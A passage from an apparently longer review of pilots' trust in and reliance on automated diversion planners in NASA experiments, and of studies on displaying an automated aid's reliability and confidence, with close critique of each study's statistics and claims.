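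Agreement on safety also rose, with F(2,22) = 4.05, and again only Control and Logic differed reliably. A rise was expected, since pilots with Value or Logic could have copied the planner's rating from the screen, but they copied surprisingly little. The averages all stayed below 0.4, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Pilots judged many options by whether they knew they could fly them, and were generally less cautious than the planner. Some ignored the safety rating scale and used their own. The pilots seem to have judged independently, but the experiment cannot show whether they judged well, because nobody flew the approaches to check whose ratings were correct.

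The displays did not reliably affect workload or the pilots' confidence in their own choices, which was high throughout. Average workload was lowest with the Value display, though this difference could easily be due to chance. The researchers suggest that pilots may have relied on the number and spent less effort on the rest.

All 12 pilots preferred Logic. One said it had helped him "catch something that I would have otherwise missed". His comment supports explanations better than the trust scores do, since it describes a decision that might have gone wrong. The preference itself is weaker evidence because Logic contained everything in the other two displays, the pilots had no time limit, and they opened the reasons only if they wanted them.

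### When the pilot had information that the planner lacked

In three scenarios, which Ho and colleagues called "equal information", the planner had the facts it needed to recommend an alternative. Weather had closed Denver in one and brought Colorado Springs below its landing limits in another. In the third, a disabled aircraft had closed the airport at Eagle.

The other three were "unequal information" scenarios. In one, a passenger fell ill on a flight from Denver to San Francisco. In another, a windshield shattered on the way to Seattle. In the third, an aircraft bound for Dallas had taken off with one of its two air-conditioning units out of order, and lost cabin pressure when the second failed. It mattered in these scenarios which airport had doctors or mechanics, but the planner had no data on either the problem or the facilities, so the runway it ranked safest might be at an unsuitable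 airport. A pilot with calibrated reliance should follow the planner's order closely in the equal scenarios and depart from it in the unequal ones where the extra facts require it.

The researchers measured agreement by rank correlation, which is 1 if the pilot and the planner put the five options in the same order, 0 if the two orders are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The lower half of the table compares each pilot's ranking with a ranking pooled from all 12 pilots' answers.

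| Average rank correlation | Control | Value | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| **With the planner:** all scenarios | 0.338 | 0.471 | 0.583 |
| **With the planner:** equal information | 0.50 | 0.783 | 0.75 |
| **With the planner:** unequal information | 0.20 | 0.158 | 0.417 |
| **With the pooled ranking:** equal information | 0.708 | 0.624 | 0.850 |
| **With the pooled ranking:** unequal information | 0.715 | 0.650 | 0.475 |

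Over all six scenarios, agreement with the planner rose from one display to the next, but differences at least this large would occur by chance about a third of the time (F(2,22) = 1.12). In the scenarios with equal information, average agreement rose when the pilots saw the success probabilities, and did not rise further when they saw the reasons. With unequal information, the probabilities made almost no difference, but average agreement more than doubled when the pilots saw the reasons.

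Taken at face value, this pattern is troubling. The gap between equal and unequal scenarios was 0.30 with Control, 0.63 with Value and 0.33 with Logic. The success probabilities seem to have raised pilots' agreement with the planner where it had the relevant facts, but not where it lacked them. The reasons seem to have undone this by raising agreement only where the planner was missing something important. Ho and colleagues suggest over-trust as one possible cause: the display may have been "too convincing" and led pilots to agree when they should have disagreed.

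This could plausibly happen when an explanation is accurate but incomplete. A statement that the crosswind at one runway is too high is useful, but it concerns only the landing. A pilot who reads a tidy account of the route, the approach and the runway may feel that he has considered the whole case, even though the account leaves out where the nearest hospital is. The explanation pilots heard for the San Antonio flight was similarly incomplete.

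The statistics give this account little support. For the unequal scenarios, F(2,22) was 0.73, and differences at least that large would occur about half the time if the displays had no effect. The rise in the equal scenarios came closer to significance, with F(2,22) = 2.99 and p of about 0.07. Ho and colleagues do not report a test of whether the displays' effect differed between the two kinds of scenario, and the troubling pattern can't be established without one.

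The samples were very small. Twelve pilots with six scenarios each produced 72 rankings, or about 12 for each combination of display and scenario type. The jump from 0.158 to 0.417 would follow if three of those 12 rankings moved by one point each, for instance from −0.2 to 0.8. No pilot saw the same scenario twice, so a pilot's rankings with two displays differ in the scenario as well as the display. For example, a pilot might have had the sick passenger with Logic and the shattered windshield with Value. If the researchers balanced the scenarios evenly, only four pilots saw any one of them with a given display. Ho and colleagues mention the differences between scenarios as another possible cause of the jump.

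The only firm statistical result in the rankings is that pilots agreed with the planner less in the unequal scenarios (averaging 0.258) than in the equal ones (0.669). The test, F(1,35) = 10.45, appears to count several answers from each pilot as independent, which overstates the certainty of the result, but the difference is large. It does not show that pilots recognised bad advice, because there was also a sizeable gap with Control, where they did not know what the planner preferred and were simply using facts about hospitals and mechanics that it left out. The scenarios also differed in that all the equal ones were flights arriving in the Denver area and all the unequal ones were flights leaving Denver.

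### What a rank correlation can hide

Even a reliable rise in agreement in the unequal scenarios might not have been a sign of over-trust. The five options often included several runways at the same airport. One of the study's worksheets lists four at Cheyenne and one at Colorado Springs. A hospital matters only to the choice between the two cities. Wind and runway length matter to the choice among Cheyenne's runways, and the planner has good data on both. If the planner's reasons helped pilots sort those runways correctly, their rankings would move closer to the planner's.

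Suppose the planner ranked Colorado Springs last, and the pilot ranked it first because the passenger needed its hospital. If he kept the planner's order for the four Cheyenne runways, the correlation would be 0. If he reversed their order, it would be −1, although he would rightly fly to Colorado Springs in both cases. A pilot who swapped only the planner's first and second options would score 0.9, even if that meant taking a sick passenger to the wrong city. Ho and colleagues do not report how often the pilots' first choice matched the planner's, which is the figure that would bear most directly on reliance.

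They would also have needed to know which first choice was right. For that they used the pooled ranking, which they call an "SME" (subject matter expert) ranking. It came from the same 12 pilots whose answers it was supposed to check, so it wasn't the independent standard its name suggests. If most of them had accepted the planner's recommendation of a poor airport, the pooled ranking would have put that airport first, and a pilot who rejected it would have appeared to be wrong. Each pilot's own answers were also part of the pool, so some agreement was built in.

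The pooled ranking can show how far the pilots agreed with one another. In the unequal scenarios, their agreement with it was lowest with Logic, at 0.475, though the researchers found no statistically significant difference between the displays on this measure. Combined with the rise in agreement with the planner, the lower agreement would fit a group in which the reasons persuaded some pilots and not others. It would fit equally well if the pilots disagreed about how much a hospital or a repair shop should count against a safer landing, as several said in interviews.

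The study was a fairly gentle test of over-trust. Before the first scenario, the researchers told the pilots that the planner had no information about the passengers or the airport's resources. They then asked for a safety rating, followed by a ranking that took everything else into account. A pilot in a real emergency gets no such prompt. The experiment provides only weak evidence that the planner's reasons swayed pilots, but if they did so under these conditions, they could do so more easily in a cockpit.

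The experiment offers even less evidence on whether the pilots' trust was calibrated. Ho and colleagues asked about trust only after a pilot had completed both scenarios with a display. Those could be two of the same kind or one of each, so the scores cannot show whether trust fell when the planner lacked relevant facts. After every scenario, they also asked how confident the pilot was that the suggested diversions were appropriate. The answers were practically the same for equal and unequal scenarios (F(1,11) = 0.10). That could mean that the pilots overlooked the planner's missing facts, or that they reasonably thought at least one of the five shuffled runways was a good option. Ho and colleagues conclude that sharing the planner's logic can help operators to place appropriate trust in it. Their data support the claim that trust was higher with Logic than with Control, but do not show whether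 that trust was appropriate.

Sadler and colleagues later used the same three displays with the planner's successor. Among other changes, the pilots in the 2014 study had asked for a way to enter the type of diversion, such as weather, medical or fuel. With this information and data on airport facilities, the planner could factor the hospital into its ranking, and pilots would no longer have to notice that the planner had left it out.

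## The Autonomous Constrained Flight Planner experiment and the ground-station trials

NASA developed the Autonomous Constrained Flight Planner between 2013 and 2017 as the successor to the Emergency Landing Planner. It ran at a ground station rather than in the cockpit, as part of a project on flying airliners with one pilot instead of two. In the main experiment, Sadler and colleagues gave 12 airline pilots six aircraft at a time to divert. They measured the pilots' trust, as Ho and colleagues had in 2014, and also logged whether the pilots checked each recommendation and whether they followed it.

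### One pilot in the air and an operator on the ground

The main motive for removing the second pilot is to save money, though Dao, Koltai and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluation of a recommender system for single pilot operations*, also mention a predicted shortage of pilots. The second pilot shares the work and provides a backup, and NASA needed a substitute for both. Battiste, Lachter and colleagues, in *Human-Automation Teaming*, describe how the researchers came to combine automation with a ground operator, who would follow many flights, much as an airline dispatcher does, and help the lone pilot when something went wrong. No such job existed in civil aviation, so the researchers recruited airline pilots and dispatchers to act as ground operators.

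In an early experiment, ten crews handled diversions both side by side and in separate rooms. When apart, the pilots became unsure which of them was flying the aircraft and whether the other had already entered a new altitude. In a second early experiment, 18 crews used a ground station with shared charts, a video link and the Emergency Landing Planner. When the captain asked for help, the person on the ground concentrated on that aircraft and stopped rerouting the others around storms. The researchers concluded that an operator helping an aircraft in trouble should hand any other flights to someone else. The pilots in Sadler and colleagues' experiment had no one to take their other flights, so it was a demanding test of whether the planner could save them work.

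### What the pilots wanted explained

In NASA's third experiment, 35 airline pilots worked as ground operators while other experienced pilots, following a script, flew the troubled aircraft. Dao and colleagues added questions about the Emergency Landing Planner to this larger study. In an emergency, such as a wheel-well fire, the operator pressed a button and received a list of runways in order of risk. They could step through the list to see each route on the map, with a short explanation of its main risks.

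The script required the captain to choose the planner's top recommendation in the end, so the trial could not measure agreement, but it did give some idea of how much the pilots checked. More than 80 per cent said they had considered at least one other airport or runway, and 43 per cent of those had considered only one. Dao and colleagues took the small number of alternatives as a sign of reasonable trust. They also suggested that this trust might be calibrated, because the pilots rarely accepted the top choice without looking at another. Almost any amount of checking would fit one of these two interpretations. To show calibration, the trial needed evidence that pilots checked or doubted the planner more when it was wrong.

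The pilots reported understanding the top recommendation in 73 per cent of the trials. Dao and colleagues acknowledge that the pilots may have worked out the reasons from their own experience. In the debriefing, many asked for better explanations. One had "no clue why the recommendations were picked", and another complained that the planner gave no reason for passing over the closest airport. He wanted a comparison with a particular alternative, which a list of the risks at the recommended runway does not provide.

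Dao and colleagues were already planning the new version, which would let operators enter the type of emergency, set limits such as a minimum runway length, and decide how much weight the planner should give to medical facilities, fuel or time. They expected this to make the planner more transparent, since operators would have supplied some of its criteria. Sadler and colleagues tested a simpler planner, which recommended the runway with the lowest estimated risk and did not let pilots adjust its priorities.

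### Six aircraft to land

Each pilot worked through six scenarios set in and around Colorado and had to land six aircraft under time pressure in each, for 36 diversions per pilot and 432 in all. The planner evaluated the runways within 200 nautical miles of an aircraft and showed its recommendation in a window on the map. Pilots could follow the recommendation or choose another runway, and they could ask the planner to evaluate any runway they were considering. They could also look up the airport's weather broadcast and the approach charts, which give the lowest cloud base and visibility allowed for a landing.

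The researchers used the three displays from the 2014 study but called the plainest one Baseline instead of Control. Value added the success probability, and Logic added the reasons for it. This time all three displays showed the planner's recommendation, so even pilots using Baseline could accept or reject it.

Each pilot used each display for two consecutive scenarios. Every scenario contained three low-risk and three high-risk aircraft. The best available runway had a success probability of 0.8 to 1.0 for a low-risk aircraft and 0.4 to 0.65 for a high-risk one. *Shaping Trust Through Transparent Design* (Lyons, Sadler and colleagues, 2017), a companion paper on the same experiment, points out that the risk was again of needing a second attempt at the landing, not of crashing.

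The computer's log provided three measures of what the pilots did with each recommendation:

- **Verification** means that the pilot looked at the weather broadcast or the approach charts on which the planner had based its recommendation.
- **Exploration** means that he asked for the planner's evaluation, or the weather, at an airport other than the recommended one.
- **Agreement** means that he sent the aircraft to the recommended runway.

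Verification in this sense could catch a mistake in how the planner had used its data, but it was less likely to reveal missing information, such as the no-fly zone that Storath and colleagues asked their pilots to imagine. Exploration could reveal an airport that the pilot preferred for a reason not included in the planner's data.

### Trust and the order of the displays

Trust was highest with Logic and lowest with Baseline (F(2,22) = 4.39). If the displays had made no difference, a result at least this large would occur about 2.5 per cent of the time. This agrees with the 2014 study and is somewhat better evidence, because the pilots had used the planner for a realistic task before they rated it. Lyons and colleagues conclude that the reasons promoted trust, but their test shows only that trust differed somewhere among the three displays. Neither paper on the experiment reports a test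 of Logic against Value, so the success probability could have produced much of the increase from Baseline to Logic.

The companion paper reports 13 pilots, whereas Sadler and colleagues report 12, and neither explains the difference. Lyons and colleagues found that the effect of the displays on trust depended on the order in which the pilots used them (F(5,7) = 12.44). Pilots rated Baseline lower when it came after one of the fuller displays, and they tended to rate Logic higher when they used it early or late in the session.

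A natural explanation for the first of these patterns is that pilots who have just been using success probabilities notice when they disappear, and may mark the planner down for it. Part of the difference in trust would then come from the contrast between displays, and the difference would be smaller among pilots who had only ever used one display, as operators at work normally would. The evidence for any particular pattern is weak, though, because there were only two or three pilots in each of the six possible orders.

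Lyons and colleagues tried to allow for display order in the main analysis by including it as a covariate, a numerical variable whose influence the test removes. The degrees of freedom they report imply that they treated the six orders as points on a single scale. That adjustment means little, because the numbers assigned to the orders were only labels. The researchers did protect the result by balancing the orders, so that each display came first, second and last about equally often. The overall difference in trust is therefore reasonably credible, but its size is uncertain.

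### When the pilots checked

With the Baseline display, the pilots verified 62 to 65 per cent of the recommendations. With the Value and Logic displays, they verified 28 to 44 per cent, depending on the display and the aircraft's risk. The difference between displays was statistically significant (p = 0.015, on a Friedman test, which ranks the displays separately for each pilot) and appeared with both high-risk and low-risk aircraft. The pilots verified a slightly larger share of recommendations for high-risk aircraft (49 per cent) than for low-risk ones (43 per cent), but this difference could easily be due to chance.

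Exploration followed a different pattern.

| | Baseline | Value | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Looked at another airport:** low-risk aircraft | 74% | 38% | 37% |
| **Looked at another airport:** high-risk aircraft | 73% | 76% | 78% |
| **Followed all six recommendations:** low-risk aircraft | 5 of 12 pilots | 8 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| **Followed all six recommendations:** high-risk aircraft | 5 of 12 pilots | 6 of 12 | 2 of 12 |

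For low-risk aircraft, exploration fell by about half when pilots could see the success probability (p = 0.018). For high-risk aircraft, it stayed at about three quarters with every display. Under time pressure, pilots using Baseline explored just as often whether an aircraft had good or poor options, although they could have looked up the weather and runway data that made the difference. The success probability seems to have helped pilots decide where to direct their effort.

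The reasons added very little to this. Exploration and verification were both almost the same with Value as with Logic. Sadler and colleagues conclude that the reasons played "little or no role" in the pilots' decisions to check. A sample of 12 could have missed a modest effect, but the averages don't suggest one. The pilots gave the planner their highest trust ratings when it showed its reasons, yet they checked its advice about as often as when it showed only a number.

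Sadler and colleagues were puzzled that when pilots saw the success probability, they verified fewer recommendations for high-risk aircraft but kept looking for other airports. They suggest that the pilots trusted the planner to estimate the risk but not to find the best alternative. A simpler possibility is that the pilots kept looking because the planner's best option was poor. No other runway can improve on a 95 per cent chance of success by more than five points, but if the planner's best option has a 50 per cent chance, an overlooked alternative could be far better. A pilot who trusted the planner's ranking equally in both cases would have good reason to look further in the second, even if the chance of finding anything was small. The experiment cannot distinguish the two explanations because the researchers did not ask the pilots why they looked.

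### The claim that transparency raised agreement

Sadler and colleagues found no significant effect of the displays on pilots' agreement with the planner's recommendations (p above 0.10). Yet they report in their abstract that greater transparency went with "higher levels of agreement", and they write in their conclusion that it played a significant role in the pilots' agreement. They also list more frequent verification at high risk among the key results in the abstract, although that difference was not significant either.

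The test found no significant effect partly because the pilots agreed with the planner so often. Average agreement ranged from 73 to 95 per cent across the combinations of display and risk. With Baseline, five of the 12 pilots followed all six recommendations for low-risk aircraft, so the other displays could not raise their agreement any further. This ceiling effect makes a real increase hard to detect, so the non-significant result is poor evidence that the displays had no effect.

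Another reason, suggested by the averages, is that the fuller displays may have raised agreement for some aircraft and lowered it for others. With Baseline, the pilots followed 79 per cent of the recommendations for low-risk and high-risk aircraft alike. With the fuller displays, agreement rose to as much as 95 per cent for low-risk aircraft. For high-risk aircraft, it was 86 per cent with one of these displays and 73 per cent with the other. The 73 per cent figure is almost certainly for Logic. Only two pilots followed every high-risk recommendation with that display, so it could have averaged 86 per cent only if each of the other ten had refused exactly one.

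If so, the pilots were least willing to follow the planner when it gave a low success probability and explained why. An account of everything wrong with a runway may discourage a pilot from using it, even if every other runway is worse. A rise in agreement for one kind of aircraft and a fall for the other would partly cancel out when the two are combined. Sadler and colleagues tested low- and high-risk aircraft separately for exploration, but they report no such tests for agreement. They call the pattern suggestive and note that their statistical methods were ill-suited to testing it.

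The pilots agreed with the planner less often for high-risk aircraft than for low-risk ones (p = 0.046). One sentence in the results states the reverse, but the percentages are clear. The planner had recommended the best available runway in every case, including the high-risk ones, so by the planner's calculation, pilots who rejected its recommendation accepted a lower probability of success. A pilot who used Value or Logic to ask about an alternative would have seen that lower probability.

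The pilots may still have had good reasons for their choices. In interviews after the experiment, they said that the most important factors in a real emergency included the distance to the airport and whether it had services and facilities for their airline. The planner considered distance, but Sadler and colleagues do not list airline facilities among the main factors in its calculation. A pilot who chose a slightly riskier runway where his airline had mechanics might have been making a mistake or exercising judgement, and nobody outside the experiment assessed which choices were right.

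For the same reason, the experiment could not measure calibrated reliance. The researchers included no recommendation that they knew to be bad. The pilots followed the high-risk recommendations less often, but by the planner's standard these were as good as the others. If that standard was correct, the lower agreement was underreliance.

### Whether less checking is a gain

An operator with six aircraft to land cannot examine everything. In Sadler and colleagues' experiment, pilots had to open separate menus for the weather broadcast and the charts, and many complained about the number of menus. If the planner's estimates are sound, it is sensible for a pilot to accept a runway with a 95 per cent chance of success and spend more time on an aircraft whose best option has a 50 per cent chance. Once the pilots could see these estimates, they came close to exploring the options this way.

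The logs recorded when each pilot asked for information and when he executed a diversion, but the paper reports no decision times, so the time the pilots saved is unknown. The paper also doesn't report whether any time saved on the other aircraft helped them choose better runways for the high-risk ones.

Success probabilities encourage pilots to check the planner least when its mistakes would do the most harm. If the planner misread the wind at an airport and gave a poor runway a success probability of 95 per cent, the number would reassure the pilot, who would be inclined not to check the weather there or look at other airports. If the planner instead made a good runway look poor, the pilot would be prompted to search.

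The verification figures give a rough idea of how much protection the fuller displays might remove. Pilots looked up the weather or the charts for about 62 per cent of the low-risk aircraft with Baseline, and for 28 to 34 per cent with the fuller displays. If an error could be caught only by looking it up, pilots would have caught at most 62 per cent of such errors with Baseline and about half as many with the other displays. But these rates come from recommendations without errors. A pilot might check a runway because it looked odd on the map, and only an experiment with planted errors could show how often that happens.

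Reasons might help pilots catch such errors. If the Logic display stated that the crosswind was light, a pilot who had just heard otherwise would have something specific to question, which a bare 95 per cent would not provide. Pilots checked as much with Value as with Logic, which suggests that the reasons did not make them more inquisitive in general. But this doesn't rule out the benefit, because the pilots had no such errors to find.

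The reasons also left at least one pilot unclear about how the planner worked. In his interview, he proposed a decision method that was effectively the one the planner already used. The Logic display described conditions on the route, the approach and the runway, but it didn't explain how the planner turned them into a ranking. Two experts who tried out the scenarios beforehand wanted to be able to change how much weight the planner gave to factors such as crosswinds or airport facilities. NASA pursued this idea in its later trials.

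### Letting operators see and change the planner's priorities

Five dispatchers and five airline pilots tested an early version of the new ground station, which alerted them to problems among many flights. They could adjust the planner's priorities and look up the weather to verify its advice. Battiste and colleagues quote one participant who liked the station because it let him verify the advice instead of trusting it blindly. Another said he was not always sure whether the planner was prioritising weather, distance or time, so he relied more on his own judgement. A lack of explanation might lead to underreliance in this way, although his judgement may have been better than the planner's.

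In the next trial, four dispatchers and two pilots each worked for 50 minutes with a set of teaming tools and for 50 minutes without them. Brandt and colleagues designed the tools so that the operator and the planner would work together more like members of a crew. Each operator followed up to 30 aircraft and had to divert about six.

For a medical emergency, the operator selected a "play", a prepared plan for that kind of event. The play made the planner give extra weight to medical facilities and arrival time, and it brought up a checklist that divided the tasks between the operator and the automation. A table then compared the leading airports by risk, fuel, arrival time, distance, services and medical care. In one example, the planner ranked Cheyenne first because a trauma centre was three nautical miles from the airport. Denver was closer to the aircraft, but its trauma centre was farther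 from the airport. An operator who thought landing sooner mattered more could move a slider and ask for a new ranking.

The Logic display in the 2016 experiment gave reasons for rating a single runway, whereas the table and sliders let the operator see what the planner had traded off between airports and how the ranking would change under other priorities. One participant said that no dispatcher would be comfortable making a decision "without knowing why".

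All six participants preferred working with the tools. After each session they also rated the planner on a scale from 1 to 9.

| Average rating, 1 to 9 | Without tools | With tools | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would rely on the recommendation without hesitation | 5.17 | 5.67 | 0.41 |
| Would rely on the planner for a very hard task with little time | 7.33 | 8.00 | 0.24 |
| The recommended diversions were acceptable | 5.33 | 6.67 | 0.12 |
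| Confidence that the recommended diversions were appropriate | 5.33 | 6.67 | 0.17 |
| Confidence that the operator's own chosen diversions were appropriate | 6.33 | 7.83 | 0.01 |

Every average rose, but only the last difference, in the operators' confidence in their own decisions, was statistically significant. That confidence is neither trust in the planner nor reliance on it. The operators may have chosen better airports with the tools, or the fuller information may have made them more confident in the same choices. Even with the tools, the average rating for relying on the planner without hesitation was close to the neutral midpoint of 5. One participant thought the planner still needed "some TLC to be trusted".

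Strybel, Keeler and colleagues report in *Measuring the Effectiveness of Human Autonomy Teaming* that the same six operators took an average of 101 seconds for each change of flight plan with the tools, against 64 seconds without them (p = 0.026). With the tools, they also spent almost twice as long looking at the planner's display, 54 seconds against 28. Moving the sliders accounts for some of the extra time, but the operators looked at the planner for longer even when they didn't move them (42 seconds, p = 0.08). Sadler and colleagues had raised the possibility that reading the reasons for a recommendation could delay an urgent decision unacceptably, and an extra 37 seconds may be dangerous with a fire on board, even if it is harmless on a diversion for weather.

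The operators spent less time on the other displays, such as the flight instruments and charts (about 10 seconds compared with 16), but the difference narrowly missed significance (p = 0.06). Strybel and colleagues had proposed time on those displays as a possible sign that operators were verifying the planner's advice. If it was, the result is consistent with the 2016 experiment, since the operators studied the planner's account of the situation more closely and consulted independent sources less. They also reported a lower workload with the tools, although they took longer. Strybel and colleagues leave open whether the extra time led to better decisions.

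The way operators used the sliders suggests how they might correct a planner instead of just accepting or refusing its advice. When a fire broke out in a lavatory, five of the six operators changed the weight on distance, so the preset priorities evidently did not match theirs. Far fewer made changes in the other emergencies, and only one did so for the passenger who needed medical attention.

Such corrections make agreement harder to interpret. If an operator moves a slider until his preferred airport ranks first and then accepts the recommendation, his choice is logged as agreement with the planner, even though he adjusted the ranking to match his preference. This could be an excellent way to use the planner if he has information that the planner lacks, but it could also make a hasty choice look independently supported. To distinguish these cases, researchers would need to record the planner's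 first recommendation as well as the final one, and judge which was better.

The trial cannot show what the explanations contributed, because the table was introduced together with the sliders, the electronic checklist and the division of tasks, and any of these could have made the work easier or the operators more confident. The published accounts also differ on what participants saw in the session without the tools. Brandt and colleagues report that a window with written reasons for the recommended airport appeared in both sessions, but Strybel and colleagues' slides show reasons on the map display only in the session with the tools. If Brandt and colleagues are right, the trial compared one form of explanation with a fuller one.

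The participants also did not always seem to understand the additions. Brandt and colleagues acknowledge in their presentation that some were unsure what a particular play was meant to achieve. An operator who does not know a play's goal can hardly judge whether its preset priorities suit the emergency.

NASA then moved the planner back into the cockpit, on a tablet. Twelve airline pilots each flew three short emergency scenarios with the teaming tools and three without. The pilots clearly preferred the tools, but Battiste and colleagues found no difference in the pilots' ratings of trust, workload or situation awareness. In their abstract, Battiste and colleagues still write that the tools produce more trust in the automation "when appropriate, and less when not". None of the trials they describe compared operators' trust in good recommendations with their trust in bad ones.

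## Telling operators how reliable the planner is

In NASA's ground-station experiment, pilots checked the planner's advice less often once they could see a percentage beside it, although the percentage did not measure how often the planner was right. Three different figures can accompany a recommendation:

- **Hit rate:** the share of all the planner's recommendations that are right, such as 86 in 100.
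- **Confidence:** the estimated probability that this particular recommendation is right. It varies from case to case.
- **Success probability:** the estimated chance that the recommended option will work, such as the chance of landing there at the first attempt.

The hit rate and the confidence indicate how reliable the planner is, whereas the success probability concerns the runway. The statements Sadler and colleagues showed pilots, which began "There is a 55% chance", gave only a success probability.

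### What a 55 per cent chance leaves open

A pilot who believes the 55 per cent still can't tell from it whether the planner has picked the best runway, because that depends on how the other runways compare and how accurate the estimates are. Suppose only two runways are within reach, and the error in each estimate follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of five percentage points. If the planner estimates 55 per cent for one runway and 54 for the other, the probability that the first is better is only about 56 per cent. If it estimates 55 and 30, the pilot sees the same 55 per cent, but that probability is above 99 per cent.

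This may help explain why Sadler and colleagues' pilots seemed to accept the planner's estimates of risk, but not that it had found the best airport. The two attitudes are consistent, because the display showed the risk but not the planner's confidence. Showing a confidence figure, or the success probability of the runner-up, might have reduced the pilots' need to ask about other runways, but the experiment tested neither.

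### When to stop following the planner

Suppose 80 per cent of cases are ordinary and the rest are unusual. The planner is right in 95 per cent of the ordinary cases and 50 per cent of the unusual ones, while a pilot deciding alone is right in 80 per cent of each.

| Correct decisions | Ordinary cases (80) | Unusual cases (20) | All cases (100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot decides alone | 64 | 16 | 80 |
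| Pilot always accepts | 76 | 10 | 86 |
| Pilot accepts only in ordinary cases | 76 | 16 | 92 |

The pilot does best if he follows the planner in ordinary cases and decides for himself in unusual ones. From a hit rate of 86 per cent, he can learn only that the planner is right more often than he is, which doesn't help him choose when to follow it. If that is all he knows, his best policy is to accept every recommendation. He might instead take the figure as a reason to accept about 86 per cent of them. Without knowing which ones to reject, he would then make about 85 correct decisions in 100, slightly fewer than if he had accepted them all.

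If the planner gave confidence figures of 95 and 50 per cent, the pilot could decide when to follow it by comparing each figure with his own 80 per cent. An explanation could also help if it let him recognise an unusual case. Both approaches assume that he knows how good his own judgement is, and that seeing the recommendation first does not impair it. The 1990s experiments give some reason to doubt the second assumption, because an early suggestion seemed to affect how pilots evaluated the alternatives. If the suggestion lowered the pilot's accuracy in unusual cases from 80 to 60 per cent, switching between the planner and his own judgement would give him 88 correct decisions instead of 92.

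### What an overall figure can do

An overall reliability figure can still help people who would otherwise misjudge the aid. Wang, Jamieson and Hollands tested this with a device that helps soldiers tell friends from enemies. Bryant (2009) summarises their work in *Combat Identification (15au)*, the closing report of a Canadian defence project. A unit on the soldier's gun sends a laser signal to the target, and a transponder on a friendly soldier's helmet replies. If no reply comes, the target may be an enemy, a neutral person or a friend without a working transponder, so the soldier has to decide how much to rely on the lack of a reply.

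The researchers worked out how much weight was right by using signal detection theory, which separates two aspects of a person's decisions. Sensitivity is the ability to tell enemies from friends, and response bias is the general readiness to shoot. In the simplest case, with only friends and enemies present and both kinds of mistake equally costly, a soldier who gets no reply should shoot if

*P*(what he sees | enemy) / *P*(what he sees | friend) > *P*(friend | no reply) / *P*(enemy | no reply).

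If 80 per cent of the targets that give no reply are enemies, the right-hand side is 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. If only 60 per cent are enemies, it is 0.67, so the soldier needs stronger visual evidence before he shoots. The value is higher still if shooting a friend is the worse mistake. Participants over-relied on the device if their bias moved too far in response to it, and under-relied if their bias moved too little. The NASA experiments had no such standard for judging reliance.

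Bryant reports that participants found it difficult to estimate the device's reliability for themselves. Once the researchers told them the true figure, their trust and reliance became appropriate. Participants who believed the device was more reliable tended to trust it more, and those who trusted it more tended to rely on it more, but beliefs and reliance did not correlate strongly. Bryant takes this to suggest that beliefs affect reliance through trust, which is consistent with the correlations but not established by them. In a second experiment, changing how the device worked affected participants' trust in it but generally not their reliance, so a trust questionnaire would have been a poor guide to their behaviour.

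Operators who aren't given a reliability figure for the aid have to estimate it from experience, and a few memorable mistakes could distort their estimates. *The Influence of Exposure and Error Type on Estimates of Automation Reliability* (2026) studies this by varying how much experience people have with an aid and how obvious its errors are.

Disclosure seems to have worked in the combat experiment by correcting participants' general readiness to shoot, but it is much less help in recognising when an aid is wrong. In *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) asked 272 people recruited online to judge from facts such as age, education and working hours whether each of 40 people earned more than $80,000 a year. Most participants saw a computer model's suggestions, which were right for 32 of the 40. Some were also told beforehand that the model was right 80 per cent of the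 time. This raised the odds that they followed a suggestion by about a third, whether the suggestion was right or wrong. Only the rise for right suggestions was statistically significant, but there were four times as many of those. Participants who saw only the suggestions made correct decisions 79.0 per cent of the time on average. Those also told the model's accuracy averaged 79.6 per cent, slightly below the 80 per cent they would have got by accepting every suggestion.

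### Confidence that changes with the case

McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, compared two ways of telling pilots how reliable an automated aid was. The aid used a neural network, a program that learns patterns from examples, to help pilots detect and handle icing in flight. Ice on an aircraft's wings or tail disturbs the airflow and can cause a stall, in which the iced surface abruptly loses much of its lift. Two groups of 15 instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator. One group knew only how reliable the aid was overall. The other also saw its current confidence, which was updated continually. According to Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, a graph showed these pilots whether the confidence was high, low or variable.

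The pilots with updated confidence had significantly fewer stalls caused by icing. They were also less inclined to follow the aid when it was wrong, and more likely to reverse their first response if it did not work. Reversing can be vital, because pilots recover from a stalled tailplane by doing roughly the opposite of what they would do for a stalled wing.

Of the experiments on reliability information, this one bears most directly on pilots' decisions. It tested experienced pilots with an aid that sometimes gave wrong advice, and it recorded stalls, which, unlike trust ratings, measure whether the pilots coped. Both groups had some reliability information, so the comparison is a fairly good test of updating it. Part of the effect could have come from reminding pilots on every approach that the aid might be wrong. McGuirl and Sarter compared the updated confidence only with a fixed figure,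 not with a display that changed at random, which would have given the same reminder.

The pilots shown updated confidence also estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely, even though the other group had been told the overall figure in a briefing. The briefing evidently did not ensure that pilots still believed or remembered the figure after 28 approaches.

A pilot using an icing aid soon sees from the aircraft's behaviour whether his response to the ice is working, so he can correct a mistake he did not notice at first. A pilot who accepts a poor airport from a diversion planner may not discover the mistake until the approach, when he has less fuel and fewer alternatives. Some of the benefit that McGuirl and Sarter found may therefore not carry over to diversions.

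Many of the icing pilots reported disagreeing with the aid whenever its confidence was low. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft regard this as a problem because the pilots rejected some low-confidence advice that was right. Whether the strategy was a mistake depends on how well the pilots would have handled the ice without help when the aid's confidence was low. In the worked example, the pilot should reject all the advice in unusual cases, even though half of it is right, because he does better alone.

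Results from other tasks are mixed. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft cite experiments in which graded alarms, with a middle level such as "potentially too high", worked better than two-level alarms. They also cite experiments by Bartlett and McCarley in which people judged whether an image contained more blue or more orange dots. An aid gave its answer and its certainty, expressed as a numerical rating, a percentage or a ratio such as 39 to 1. None of these formats helped people use the aid better. Changing the format alone therefore seems unlikely to make confidence information useful.

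### Explanations compared with reliability information

Operators could in principle use reliability information to decide when to check a recommendation, and an explanation to check it. Two experiments at the University of Western Australia tested how these work together. In both, participants chose which uncrewed vehicles, such as drones and robotic boats, to send on a mission, with advice from a program called the Recommender.

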